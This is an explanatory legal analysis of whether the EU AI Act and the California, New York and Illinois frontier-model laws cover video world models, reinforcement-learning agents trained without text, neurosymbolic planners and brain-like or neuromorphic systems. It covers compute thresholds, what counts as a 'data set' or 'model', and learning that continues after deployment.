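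Nvidia's Cosmos models can generate video from a written description. The company selected clips from 20 million hours of video showing traffic, hands at work, people moving and natural scenes. It trained all the models in the first Cosmos paper over three months on a cluster of 10,000 chips. Even if every chip had run constantly at its peak 16-bit speed, the total would have been about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the state threshold. That total is hundreds of times the Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP, so each of the larger models almost certainly exceeded the Commission's threshold.

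Cosmos therefore meets both parts of the criterion, and the larger Cosmos models are probably general-purpose. Nvidia could argue that Cosmos only simulates physical systems, like the narrow model in the Commission's example, but that model could not generate video from text. Nvidia released the larger models in January 2025, so it would have until August 2027 to comply for those versions.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 does not use text. Its developers hid parts of videos and trained it to predict lists of numbers that summarise the missing parts, rather than the pictures themselves. This means the model does not need to predict irrelevant details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, a version of it could plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

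V-JEPA 2 has slightly more than a billion parameters and learned by self-supervision from over a million hours of video, so it fits recital 98 almost perfectly. But it fails the Commission's output criterion and, by a rough estimate, its compute criterion. It also does very little alone. It needs an attached language model to answer questions about a video and a planning program to move a robot. Burden and colleagues argue that evaluators should consider such added components because these affect what a model can do. If the Commission agreed, V-JEPA 2 would look considerably more general than its own output suggests.

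The question will matter more if companies train much larger models of this kind. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs in Paris to develop world models because he thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. World Labs, founded by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, sells a model called Marble that creates three-dimensional scenes from text, pictures or video. Each company reportedly raised about $1 billion in early 2026, so either could probably afford the $153 million estimated earlier for a training run just above 10^26 operations.

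Marble would be slightly hard to classify under the EU criterion, because a three-dimensional scene is neither an image nor a video. A regulator could reasonably treat the scene as both, since a user can look at it from any angle or move a virtual camera through it. A very large successor to V-JEPA 2 would be harder to classify, because it might have no output that a person could read or watch.

In California, the developer of such a model could argue that it was not "designed for generality of output" because it produces only lists of numbers. That argument would also exclude ChatGPT, since a language model produces only numbers, which another program turns into text. A court would therefore have to consider what people can do with the numbers.

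## Would a general agent trained by reinforcement learning be covered?

A company that trained a general agent by reinforcement learning, without any text, would most likely have duties under the EU AI Act and the three state laws, provided the agent really could do many different things. In the EU, the company could argue that its agent fails the Commission's indicative criterion, which covers models that generate language, or images or video from text. In the United States, it could argue that an agent that learns only from its own experience was never trained on a "data set". No court or regulator seems to have considered either argument, and nobody appears to have built an agent general enough to test them.

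### Chatbots, game players and general agents

Developers use reinforcement learning in three kinds of system. The most common is a language model that is trained further after it has learned to predict text. The developer might reward it for correct answers in mathematics or for programs that pass their tests. If the model is large enough, the laws cover it because of what it could do before this extra training, and the extra training doesn't change that. The Commission treats a provider's further development of a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the state laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning toward the total. Both would do so even if the reinforcement learning took more compute than the text prediction.

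AlphaZero, a program from the Google laboratory DeepMind, learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Over millions of practice games it found strategies that had taken people millennia to develop, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019). Its learning method is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go. The laws regulate models, not learning methods, and each network is too narrow for the EU definition. The networks are also not "adaptable" in the sense of the state laws, because DeepMind had to start again from random numbers to get a Go player.

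The difficult case is a general agent that learns many kinds of task from its own experience, without training on human writing. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, predict that such agents will come to dominate the field. They think that language models became general because human writing covers so many tasks, but that imitating people will not take a system far beyond what people know. Game-playing systems such as AlphaZero made discoveries, but only in closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward.

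Silver and Sutton want to combine the generality of language models with the ability of game-playing systems to discover things. Their agent would act and learn continuously for months or years, whereas a chatbot mostly has short conversations. Its rewards would come from measurable results instead of a person's opinion of its answers. For example, an agent looking for a stronger material might be rewarded for the material's tensile strength in a simulator. The agent would also predict the consequences of possible actions before choosing one.

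### Who is trying to build one?

Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describes a system that would discover everything for itself, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs, with "No pre-training". Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have co-founded a lower-profile company, Oak Lab. They also want agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

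Ineffable could probably afford to pass every compute threshold in these laws. It has arranged to use Google Cloud's new Vera Rubin chips, according to *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026). At the speed and price ($2 per chip-hour) assumed earlier, a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations would cost about $417 million. There is no public sign that the company plans a run of that size.

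The agents trained in DeepMind's 2021 XLand project may be the closest thing to a general agent of this kind. They practised about 700,000 different games in 4,000 simulated worlds and could cope with some games they had never seen, including a form of hide-and-seek, but only inside the same simple simulator. Silver and Sutton accept that earlier reinforcement-learning agents did not progress from simulators to open-ended reality.

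### An agent that never reads or writes

Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train an agent in thousands of simulated kitchens, workshops, laboratories and offices. The trained agent can assemble furniture, run a centrifuge, sort photographs on a computer and edit a video. It was not trained on a collection of text and produces no language. Customers tell it what to do by demonstrating the job or showing it a picture of the result they want.

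The agent is an AI model that other companies could build into their products, so it meets the EU definition if it is general and competent enough. It is far above the compute threshold in the Commission's criterion but does not produce the kinds of output the criterion requires. The company's lawyer would therefore have to consider the exception in paragraph 20 of the guidelines for models that prove to be general. The agent's tasks involve furniture, centrifuges and video editing, which have little in common, so it very likely qualifies. Recital 97 also mentions reinforcement learning as one way to train general-purpose models.

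The Commission's example of a video game model that falls outside the rules is one trained "specifically" for games that can only do a narrow set of things. The company might argue that this example covers its agent, because its simulated worlds are technically video games. But an agent can learn skills in simulated worlds that it can use elsewhere, as airline pilots do in flight simulators.

A better reply is that the agent is not yet competent. Robots often do worse in a real kitchen than in a simulated one, because real floors are slippery and real drawers stick. If this agent dropped half the plates, the company could say that the agent performed many tasks but few of them competently. This argument would be weaker for the computer tasks, since a simulated desktop can be practically identical to a real one.

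The agent might also count as producing language. Silver and Sutton expect their agents to run code and send commands directly to other programs. Since the European Commission counts code as text, an agent that types a formula into a spreadsheet has arguably generated text. If a regulator accepted that argument, many computer-using agents would meet the criterion without ever holding a conversation. The Commission favoured language because it is used to communicate and reason. An agent that only types file names does neither, but one that writes its own programs comes much closer.

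If the agent is general-purpose, the Act also presumes that it has systemic risk, because its compute is far above 10^25 FLOP. The company can try to rebut this by showing that the agent's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. It might point out that the agent would score zero on the tests used to compare leading chatbots. But the Commission puts the burden of proof on the company, and the company's duties continue during the review. Promising good safeguards would not help, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent.

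Notification could be awkward for a company training an agent by reinforcement learning, because it would have to decide whether the model was general-purpose before anyone could test it. The Commission expects a provider to estimate its compute before the main training run, so the two-week deadline for notification can start that early. A developer of a large language model can be fairly sure that training on a broad range of text will produce a general model, but a company starting a huge reinforcement-learning run may not know whether the agent will be versatile or only able to do a narrow task, such as stacking virtual boxes.

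The required summary of training content would also suit this company poorly. It has no books or websites to list, although its simulated worlds might contain other people's games, maps or product designs. The AI Office might still enforce the requirement. In August 2026 it sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

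### What the Commission says about AI agents

The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, which answers companies' questions about the law, says that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model "are sufficient to cover AI agents". It does not say which agents contain a general-purpose model, but it assumes that an agent will "typically" contain at least one. It says it can't be more precise because the law does not define "AI agent".

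The assumption is sensible for the agents on sale today, most of which are language models connected to a browser or other tools. But it leaves open whether the network of an agent trained from scratch is a general-purpose model. If it is not, the agent is only an AI system, and the duties for general-purpose models do not apply.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, similarly said in April 2026 that the act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). The act defines such a system as one based on a general-purpose AI model, so her statement also assumes that agents are built on such a model. The Service Desk describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

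Its answer is more useful on systemic risk, where it says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates a model below the compute threshold. A general agent trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, might therefore be a better candidate for designation than a chatbot of the same size.

### Does a first reinforcement-learning run count as "pre-training"?

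Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks throughout a model's lifecycle, which the European Commission considers to begin with the "large pre-training run". For a chatbot, this is the long stage of training to predict text. Ineffable's investors say its system will have no pre-training. On a literal reading, the lifecycle of such a model would never begin, and its provider could argue that the duties tied to that lifecycle never started.

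That reading is hard to defend, because the Commission explains the term in a footnote by the run's purpose. Pre-training is the foundational run, on a large amount of data, "to build the model's general capabilities", and it may be preceded by smaller experiments and followed by fine-tuning. A first reinforcement-learning run that teaches an agent most of what it knows fits this description well. The only doubt is whether simulated experience counts as "data", and years of it are a large amount of data in the ordinary sense. The prefix "pre-" suggests that another stage will follow, but the footnote says only that one may.

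The lifecycle rule works less well for an agent that learns continuously. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* describes Silver's plan for agents that keep adapting over months or years, whereas companies now usually train a model and then release it. The Commission's approach would treat such an agent as the same model for as long as its provider develops it. The provider would have to keep the documentation up to date, perhaps every time the agent learned an important new skill.

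Learning after release could also push an agent over the systemic-risk threshold. If a company released an agent after 8 × 10^24 FLOP of training, and the agent used another 3 × 10^24 to learn while working for customers, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25. The company could argue that the later learning does not count, because recital 111 describes cumulative compute as covering activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". But the Commission tells providers to track compute throughout the model's lifecycle, including while people are using it. This suggests the Commission would count the later learning, at least when the provider carries it out, though the recital makes this uncertain.

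### Which computation counts?

Reinforcement learning uses compute in three main ways: simulating the virtual world, running the agent's network to choose actions, and adjusting the network's parameters according to the rewards. The first two make up the agent's practice and can take far more compute than the third, whereas training a model to predict text uses nearly all its compute to adjust parameters. DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate AlphaZero's practice games and fewer than a hundred newer chips to train the network on them.

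The European Commission counts compute in two ways in Annex A.1 of its guidelines. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, it counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters. To determine whether a model passes 10^25 FLOP, a provider must generally include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

This wider count includes the compute a model uses to generate training data that is not publicly accessible, even if the developer discards some of it. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, but must count the compute for all 100. By the same reasoning, if an agent tries to open a door 100 times and learns from its ten best attempts, its developer must count the compute for all 100 attempts.

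The table divides the hypothetical agent's 3 × 10^26 operations among the three uses. The split is invented, but it shows where the rules are unclear.

| Use of compute | Operations | Counts towards the EU's 10^25? | Counts towards the states' 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the agent's parameters | 0.8 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing actions during practice | 1.7 × 10^26 | Yes, as generated training data | Probably |
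| Running the simulated worlds | 0.5 × 10^26 | Unclear | Unclear |

Floating-point operations in the simulator probably count toward the threshold, although the Commission's annex does not mention simulators. A simulator clearly contributes to what the agent learns, so the general rule seems to include it, and Recital 111 lists "synthetic data generation" among the activities that count. There is some doubt because the annex's example refers to "forward passes", which means running data through a neural network, and an ordinary physics program contains no neural network. A provider close to the threshold would therefore want to ask the AI Office.

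Some compute is exempt, including the compute for training separate helper models. These include reward models, which score the agent's behaviour, and value functions, which estimate how much reward the agent can still expect. Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to turn a user's goal into a reward, and the compute for training that network would probably be exempt too.

The exemption is confusing when the agent and its helper share a network, as they did in AlphaZero. The Commission exempts the helper even if it "coincides with" the main model, but also says to count compute that directly contributes to changes in the main model's parameters. With a shared network, the same calculation trains both the helper and the main model, so a cautious provider would count it.

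None of this affects the result for the imaginary agent in the EU, because adjusting the parameters alone takes eight times the EU's compute threshold. But it could change the result in California. Adjusting the parameters takes 8 × 10^25 operations, which is too few to make the agent a frontier model, but counting the practice as well brings the total to 2.5 × 10^26, and the agent could then be one.

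The state laws have no equivalent of Annex A.1. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the compute total includes "computing for the original training run", which surely covers the agent's practice if that is how it learns. Integer operations also count, so the company could not exclude a simulator's computing on the grounds that much of it uses whole numbers.

### Is an agent's own experience a "broad data set"?

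The California, New York and Illinois laws apply only to a model that was "trained on a broad data set" and meets their requirements of general output and adaptability. An agent that learned everything by acting may not have been trained on a data set at all, and this would be the company's best argument that the laws don't cover it.

In ordinary speech, a data set is something people have collected, and training a model "on" it suggests that it exists before the training begins. Someone who learns to ride a bicycle gains experience, but nobody would say she learned from a data set. *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore*, an IBTimes UK article about the start-up Induction Labs, draws a similar distinction between experience that a model generated for itself and a manually assembled data set.

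Specialist usage also helps the company somewhat. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a foundation model as typically a large language model trained on broad data. The company could add that the Stanford researchers who popularised the term, and later the European Parliament, wrote "broad data", while California's legislators wrote "a broad data set", which sounds more like a finished collection. There seems to be no record that the legislators meant anything by the change, and it may just be a drafter's habit.

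The attorney general could answer that Silver and Sutton, the leading advocates of the method, define experience as "data that is generated by the agent interacting with its environment". If experience is data, a large body of it can reasonably be called a data set.

Many reinforcement-learning programs also keep a replay buffer, which is a record of what the agent observed, what it did and what reward it got, and train the network on samples from it. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, trained on positions from its most recent 500,000 games. A file of 500,000 games is a data set by almost any definition, even if a computer played both sides.

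Some programs have no replay buffer and delete each batch of experience after using it for an update. A court would probably be reluctant to accept a company's argument that such an agent has only a passing stream of data, because a developer could then escape the law by deleting files sooner, with no effect on what the agent could do. Language-model developers can also stream text through a training run without keeping it, and the text is still the model's training data.

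Another California law supports the same conclusion. AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data sets they used, including whether they used synthetic data generation or continuously use it. The legislators evidently thought a summary of data sets could cover generated data. They were probably thinking of artificial text and images, so the comparison is helpful but not conclusive.

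AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics program, shows how hard it would be to exclude generated data. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning. If only collected data counted, its data set would contain about a thousandth of the proofs used in its training.

On balance, a court should treat recorded experience as a data set, especially if it reads the law broadly to protect the public. This question is harder to decide than the EU one about self-supervision, because the disputed words here are a condition, while those in the EU text are only an example.

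The experience must also be broad. AlphaZero's millions of chess games cover only chess. Ten thousand versions of one kitchen, with different wall colours and floors, would be varied to an engineer but would teach only kitchen work. The imaginary agent practised in kitchens, workshops, laboratories and offices, so its experience covers a wide range of skills, which is how the staff of California's legislature understood the term. Companies may be able to measure breadth. Induction Labs claims that its exploring model reached up to five times more diverse situations than one following a fixed strategy.

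Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it* describes a study at Tel Aviv University and Stanford in which researchers trained two small models together. One wrote short programs that produced sequences of symbols, and the other learned to predict the next symbol. With more compute, the second model got better at predicting text, images, music and DNA, although its training had included none of them. The researchers call this a proof of concept, and the method can't teach a model facts about the world. But a much larger successor might be quite general without having learned from data on any subject. It could meet the EU definition, which does not require broad training data, but not the state definitions.

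The imaginary agent should meet the other state conditions more easily. Its movements and mouse clicks can serve many purposes, and it can learn new jobs from demonstrations. The company might argue that it designed the agent only to maximise one reward, such as the profit of a simulated business, and that the other skills were a by-product. Silver and Sutton discuss the idea that a single reward in a complex world may be enough to produce broad intelligence. A court would probably look at the product's features, in which case the single goal the company designed it for won't matter much.

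### What changes if the agent learns to talk?

Giving the agent a language interface changes its position under EU law only if the agent's model itself generates language. An agent that merely understood typed instructions would still fail the criterion, which asks for language as an output. (A written instruction that produces a movement is not text-to-image or text-to-video either.)

The company might instead connect the agent to a separate language model that turned requests into goals and described the results. If that language model were general-purpose, its provider would have the duties for it. But the agent's own network would be no more able to write than before. The Service Desk treats an interface as a component of an AI *system*, so adding one does not automatically change the model inside. If the company merged the two networks or trained them further as one, they would be much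 harder to call separate models, and the Commission would include the compute used to produce the language model's parameters in the cumulative total.

If the company trained the agent itself to speak or write, the agent would clearly meet the criterion. The table compares this version with the version that does neither. It assumes that the company offers the agent where these laws apply and that the New York and Illinois acts have taken effect.

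| Law | Silent agent | Agent that generates language |
|---|---|---|
| EU, first set of duties | Fails the criterion; very likely covered under paragraph 20 | Meets the criterion; covered unless the company can show that it is narrow |
| EU, systemic risk | Presumed, if the agent is general-purpose | Presumed |
| California and New York | Probably covered; the main doubts are "data set" and how to count compute | Almost certainly covered if it learned language from a broad text collection; otherwise the same doubts |
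| Illinois | As in California, if the agent fits the borrowed definition of artificial intelligence | Same, with the same condition |

Under the state laws, it matters how the agent learned language. It might learn as a child does, by talking with people and seeing what happens. Silver and Sutton point out that animals communicate through the same senses and movements they use for everything else. In that case, the argument about the data set would be the same as before. The argument would be much weaker if the company took the easier route and trained the agent on a large collection of web pages, because the state laws do not say that most of a model's training must use a broad data set, or that this training must come first. The company could lose its best argument by including a text stage of 10^24 operations, about a third of one per cent of the agent's total compute.

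## Would neurosymbolic or brain-like systems be covered?

Under the EU AI Act, a neurosymbolic or brain-like system could be a general-purpose AI model if it is general enough, but its developer could dispute which part of it is "the model". California and New York define "model" more broadly, so this dispute matters less there. Both states, like Illinois, require a frontier model to have been trained on a broad data set with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. This requirement is hard to apply to some brain-like systems, because they would not be trained in the usual sense or would run on hardware that performs neither kind of operation. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on a neurosymbolic or brain-like system.

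### What is "the model" in a neurosymbolic system?

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models, but it defines "AI system" and not "AI model". According to recital 97, a model is an essential component of a system and becomes a system only when a developer adds further components, such as a user interface. This distinction works well for a chatbot, where the trained network is the model and the website around it is part of the system. But in a neurosymbolic system, the network may do only part of the reasoning, and the rest may be done by hand-written rules, a search program or a proof checker (which verifies each step of a mathematical argument).

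In a preliminary 2024 report quoted by Burden and colleagues, the Joint Research Centre proposed defining an AI model broadly, as an abstraction of part of the world, "parametrised or not", that is usually trained from data. A set of hand-written rules about chemistry could fit, since the definition requires neither parameters nor training. Elsewhere the report includes any physical, mathematical or logical representation that someone uses to draw inferences from inputs. But it was an internal scientific report, and a court would not have to follow it.

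*Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, which draws on a review of 896 academic papers and more than 80 official documents, recommends a much narrower definition for practical use. A model consists of its trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them, while planning modules, tools and databases belong to the system. This definition applies only to systems based on neural networks. The paper's more general definition describes a model as the "reasoning or knowledge core" of a system, which could include a rule base. The paper also allows that a system might have no distinct part that could be called the model, although in its assessment all important current systems have one.

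The same study traces much of the vocabulary in AI laws to the OECD. In 2019 the OECD wrote that a model could be based on "data and/or expert knowledge", which would cover hand-written rules. This slightly supports the broad reading, but the OECD later used "model" in several conflicting ways, so its documents can't settle the question.

### What recital 12 adds

Recital 12 makes clear that AI need not learn from data. It lists two families of techniques that allow a system to infer: machine learning, and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) include deductive engines, expert systems and search methods in the second family. One example is an early medical program that drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms using rules taken from doctors.

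The recital also excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". This exclusion is hard to apply, because people wrote the doctors' rules too. The European Commission puts a traditional chess program, which searches through possible moves and scores positions with a fixed formula, outside the definition, even though it lists search as an AI technique. The exclusion should not apply to a neurosymbolic system, because at least one of its parts has learned from data.

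Recital 12 is about AI *systems*, and the Commission expressly left the difference between systems and general-purpose models out of those guidelines. The recital still helps interpret "AI" in "AI model". If logic and encoded knowledge count as AI techniques in a system, it would be odd if they didn't also count as AI in the system's model.

A system with no learned part could in principle be a general-purpose AI model, since Article 3(63) does not require training. It would not meet the Commission's indicative criterion, because it would have no training compute, and the state laws would not cover it, because nobody had trained it. Nobody has come close to building a generally capable system this way. The Cyc project began encoding common sense by hand in 1984 and accumulated millions of rules without producing one.

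### AlphaGeometry: a network and a rule engine

Whether a definition covers a neurosymbolic system can depend on which parts count as the model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh et al., 2024), combines a rule engine with a small language model. The engine deduces everything it can from a geometry problem. If that doesn't solve the problem, the language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a line, and the engine runs again.

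On 30 problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the engine solved 14 alone and 25 with the network's help. Whether the model can prove difficult theorems depends on whether the engine counts as part of it, because the network alone can only suggest what to draw next.

The answer makes no legal difference for AlphaGeometry itself, because the combined system only does geometry. Its training compute was also far too low. The network had 151 million parameters and trained on about 100 million artificial proofs. By the usual formula, reaching 10^23 FLOP would have taken about 1.1 × 10^14 tokens, or more than a million tokens per proof in a single pass through the data.

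### A general system that relies on rules

The answer would matter for a system that could do many things. Suppose a company sells a planning system to hospitals, factories and laboratories. Its neural network turns camera images and instrument readings into symbols, such as "valve 3 is open". A search program combines these symbols with 50,000 rules to make a plan, and a checker rejects any plan that would break a safety rule. The system can schedule operations, lay out a pipe network and plan a chemical synthesis. It produces no language, and the company trained the network with 2 × 10^26 operations, so the amount of compute is not in dispute.

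The company would argue that the network is the model and that it only labels things. On that reading, the model lacks generality, and the company has no duties under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The narrow definition in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* supports this argument, as does recital 98, where the legislators measured a model by its number of parameters.

The AI Office could treat the network, rules and search program together as the model, because none of them can make a plan alone. This reading fits the legislators' decision to define general-purpose models by what they can do. It would also prevent a company from avoiding the law by moving abilities from the network into ordinary code.

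A third option is to treat the network as the model but judge it by what it can do inside a larger system. Burden and colleagues take this approach, discussed earlier for V-JEPA 2, partly because Article 3(63) requires that other developers can integrate the model into their systems. Taken too far, this approach would make almost anything count as general-purpose, even a thermostat connected to a very capable building-management system.

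A reasonable test would treat parts as one model if they work together to produce one answer and have little use separately. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* applies a similar test to networks made of several trained parts, though not to hand-written rules. Under this test, the planning system's custom rules would belong to the model. Lean, the public proof checker that DeepMind's AlphaProof uses, would be a separate tool because mathematicians also use it without AlphaProof.

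The broad reading seems slightly better for the planning system, but this is a much closer question than whether the EU definition requires self-supervision. The study warns against stretching the word "model" to cover systems that have no clear model, and recommends that legislators write an explicit provision instead. A judge cannot write that provision, and might hesitate to approve a fine based on a term the act leaves undefined.

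The company can't avoid the question by selling everything as a single product. The study argues that a provider still has a model provider's duties if its product contains a general-purpose model. It also endorses a proposal that providers should state in their documentation where their model ends. That would at least show a regulator what the company was claiming, but the company's claim should not settle the legal question.

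### California's broad "model" and narrow "model weight"

California's definition makes it easier to treat the whole planning system as the model. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the definition of a model opens with "engineered or machine-based system", the phrase the US standards agency NIST used in 2023 to define an AI *system*. California thus defines a model in the terms usually used for a system, so the network, rules, search program and checker could all be parts of one model.

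The planning system could then meet the other conditions. The company trained part of it on images and readings from many industries, and the statute does not say that every part must be trained. Its plans are varied, and engineers can adapt it to a new field by adding rules, which may be enough because the word "adaptable" does not specify retraining. In Illinois, which has no definition of "artificial intelligence model", the company could more easily argue that only the network counts as the model.

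Even California's law evidently treats some software around a model as separate from it, since its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a frontier model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The company could argue that its rule library is "other software", but this would be hard to defend if the library came with the network and neither worked without the other.

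SB 53 defines a "model weight" much more narrowly, as a numerical parameter in a frontier model that training adjusts and that helps turn inputs into outputs. This definition does not exclude models that also contain rules, but it limits two safety provisions. Large frontier developers must describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, and unauthorised access to weights that leads to death or injury is a critical safety incident.

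Thieves who copied the planning system's 50,000 rules would take most of what makes it useful without taking any model weights. The theft would not be an incident under the provision on weights, even if someone died as a result, but it could qualify under another provision if it led to a catastrophe. A confidence score attached to a rule would count as a weight if training had adjusted it, because the score is a numerical parameter.

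### Four kinds of brain-like system

People use "brain-like" for several quite different technologies, and the definitions treat them differently.

| Kind of system | Is it a "model"? | Was it "trained"? | Is there a "data set"? | What could a developer count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-inspired software on ordinary chips | Yes | Yes | Same dispute as for agents that learn from experience | Ordinary operations |
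| Spiking or analogue hardware | Yes | Usually | Depends on how it learned | Spiking: often integer operations. Analogue: arguably nothing |
| Brain emulation | Probably | Probably not | Probably not | Operations used to fit the copy to the brain |
| Living neurons | Probably | Yes, in the ordinary sense | Same dispute as for agents | Only operations in the attached computer |

Brain-inspired software is the simplest case. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, expects the most powerful future AI to be brain-like. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he describes a large part that learns from scratch and a smaller, mostly fixed part that supplies rewards and drives, as the brainstem and hypothalamus do in people. Legally, this system is close to the general agent trained by reinforcement learning. The fixed part raises the same question as a rule library, but the answer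 would matter less because the learning part would hold most of the system's abilities.

Spiking chips, such as Intel's Loihi, contain artificial neurons that send a signal only when their activity passes a certain level. Analogue chips calculate with physical quantities instead of digits. In one design, a voltage and a component's conductance represent two numbers, and the current through the component is their product. Either kind of chip can hold a trained network, and the hardware should not affect whether that network is a model. Developers often train the network on ordinary chips and transfer it afterwards, so they can count the computation used in training as usual.

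A brain emulation would be a computer copy of a particular brain, made by mapping its neurons and connections and then simulating them. In 2024, scientists published a map of the about 139,000 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain, and they have used it to simulate how the fly responds to taste. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and nobody knows how to copy one. An emulation would fit the older meaning of "model", a representation of something else, but its developer would have copied its abilities from a brain instead of producing them through training.

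This difference would matter a great deal under the state laws. A working copy of a chemist's brain could talk, plan experiments and learn new jobs, yet it might not be "trained on a broad data set". The attorney general could argue that the chemist's education was the training, but few people would call someone's life a data set. The EU definition does not require training, so the copy would very likely be a general-purpose AI model, unless a court decided that it was not artificial intelligence at all. (Whether it had rights of its own would be a separate and harder question.)

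Living neurons are the strangest case. The Australian company Cortical Labs already sells a device that connects human neurons, grown from stem cells, to a computer. In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (2022), Kagan and colleagues reported that a similar culture got better at the video game Pong. The researchers gave it predictable electrical signals when it hit the ball and random ones when it missed.

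The European Commission says biological or organic systems can be "machine-based" as long as they provide computational capacity. In California, the word "engineered" should cover them even if a court thought that a dish of cells was not a machine. But a cell culture that can only play Pong is too narrow for any of these laws. A more capable culture would still have no model weights in California's sense, because the strength of a connection between living cells is a physical property, not a stored number.

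### Which operations count?

The EU counts only floating-point operations, while California, New York and Illinois also count integer operations. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the act's definitions, defines a floating-point operation in point 67 as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, which computers store as an integer scaled by an exponent. For example, 0.15 can be written as 15 × 10^-2, though computers normally use powers of two.

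Taken literally, "assignment" would include storing a number in memory, which engineers do not normally count as an operation and which the Commission's formula for language models leaves out. The Commission also tells providers to count every operation equally, whatever its floating-point precision, so a developer cannot lower its total by using less precise numbers.

A developer might try to lower the number of floating-point operations by training with integers. This would not always work, because some chips use formats in which a block of integers shares one exponent, and these numbers probably fit the definition in point 67. But training on a spiking chip that used only plain integers would use no floating-point operations, however long it took.

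California's wording closes this gap, but its legislators did not explain how to count integer operations. Ordinary programs use integer operations for bookkeeping, such as tracking where data sits in memory, and a literal count would include them all. It is also unclear which operations to count on spiking chips. Suppose a chip has 100 billion connections and updates 1,000 times a second, but each connection carries a signal only once a second on average. Counting every connection at every update gives 10^14 operations a second, while counting only the signals gives 10^11. The lower figure is more faithful to the statute, because the chip saves energy by not performing the other operations.

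An analogue chip fits neither law well, because it handles voltages and currents, not integers or floating-point numbers. A regulator could estimate how many operations a digital computer would need to do the same work. This would serve the purpose of the thresholds, but both laws name a kind of operation and neither mentions an equivalent, so a company facing a penalty would have a good argument against the conversion. Living neurons raise the same problem, though operations in any computer attached to them could still be counted.

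The EU's extra duties for models with systemic risk could still apply to providers of models that use such hardware. The European Commission explains that a general-purpose model below the compute threshold has systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and its provider has the extra duties as soon as they do. But the AI Office might have to find such a model on its own, because the Commission currently links notification only to compute thresholds.

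The state laws have no such fallback, however capable the model is.

### When is a system that keeps learning "trained"?

Byrnes expects brain-like AI to keep learning while in use, as brains do, and sees no fundamental difference between training it and deploying it. The laws do not prohibit such systems, but much of their wording assumes that a developer trains a model first and releases it later.

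The EU definition causes little difficulty, because it depends on what a model can do, not on whether its training has finished. The definition of an AI system also recognises that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission interprets this as learning that changes a system's behaviour during use, and says that such learning is optional.

Continual learning does affect the provider's paperwork. The European Commission's copy of the act defines training data as data used to train a system by "fitting its learnable parameters". If a household robot records a customer cooking and adjusts its parameters in response, the recording becomes training data, and the provider may need to update its public summary of training content. If the robot only saves the recipe in a file, the recording is not training data under this definition. The distinction makes sense for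 today's language models, which often keep notes about a user without changing their parameters. It would be much harder to apply to a brain-like system that stored its memories in the same connections it used for everything else.

AlphaProof kept training on variations of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems while it was solving them, but it would have remained one model under the Commission's lifecycle rule.

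The harder case is learning that happens at a customer's site. A hospital group with no AI engineers might buy a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and its copy might then use another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to learn from daily work. That would exceed a third of the original compute, the threshold above which the European Commission normally treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one.

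The group would have a good argument that it had not modified anything, because it was using the product as the provider designed it. It would also have a provider's duties only if it placed its version on the market, for example by selling it to other hospitals. Even then, according to Orrick, its duties would cover only the modification.

California's wording is less suited to continual learning. The compute count includes later changes that "the developer applies". If a developer collects experience from all its customers and uses it to update a central model, that compute clearly counts. If each customer's copy learns separately, the developer could argue that it applied nothing. It would also be wrong to add up the compute that 1,000 separate copies used to learn, because no single copy has benefited from all of it.

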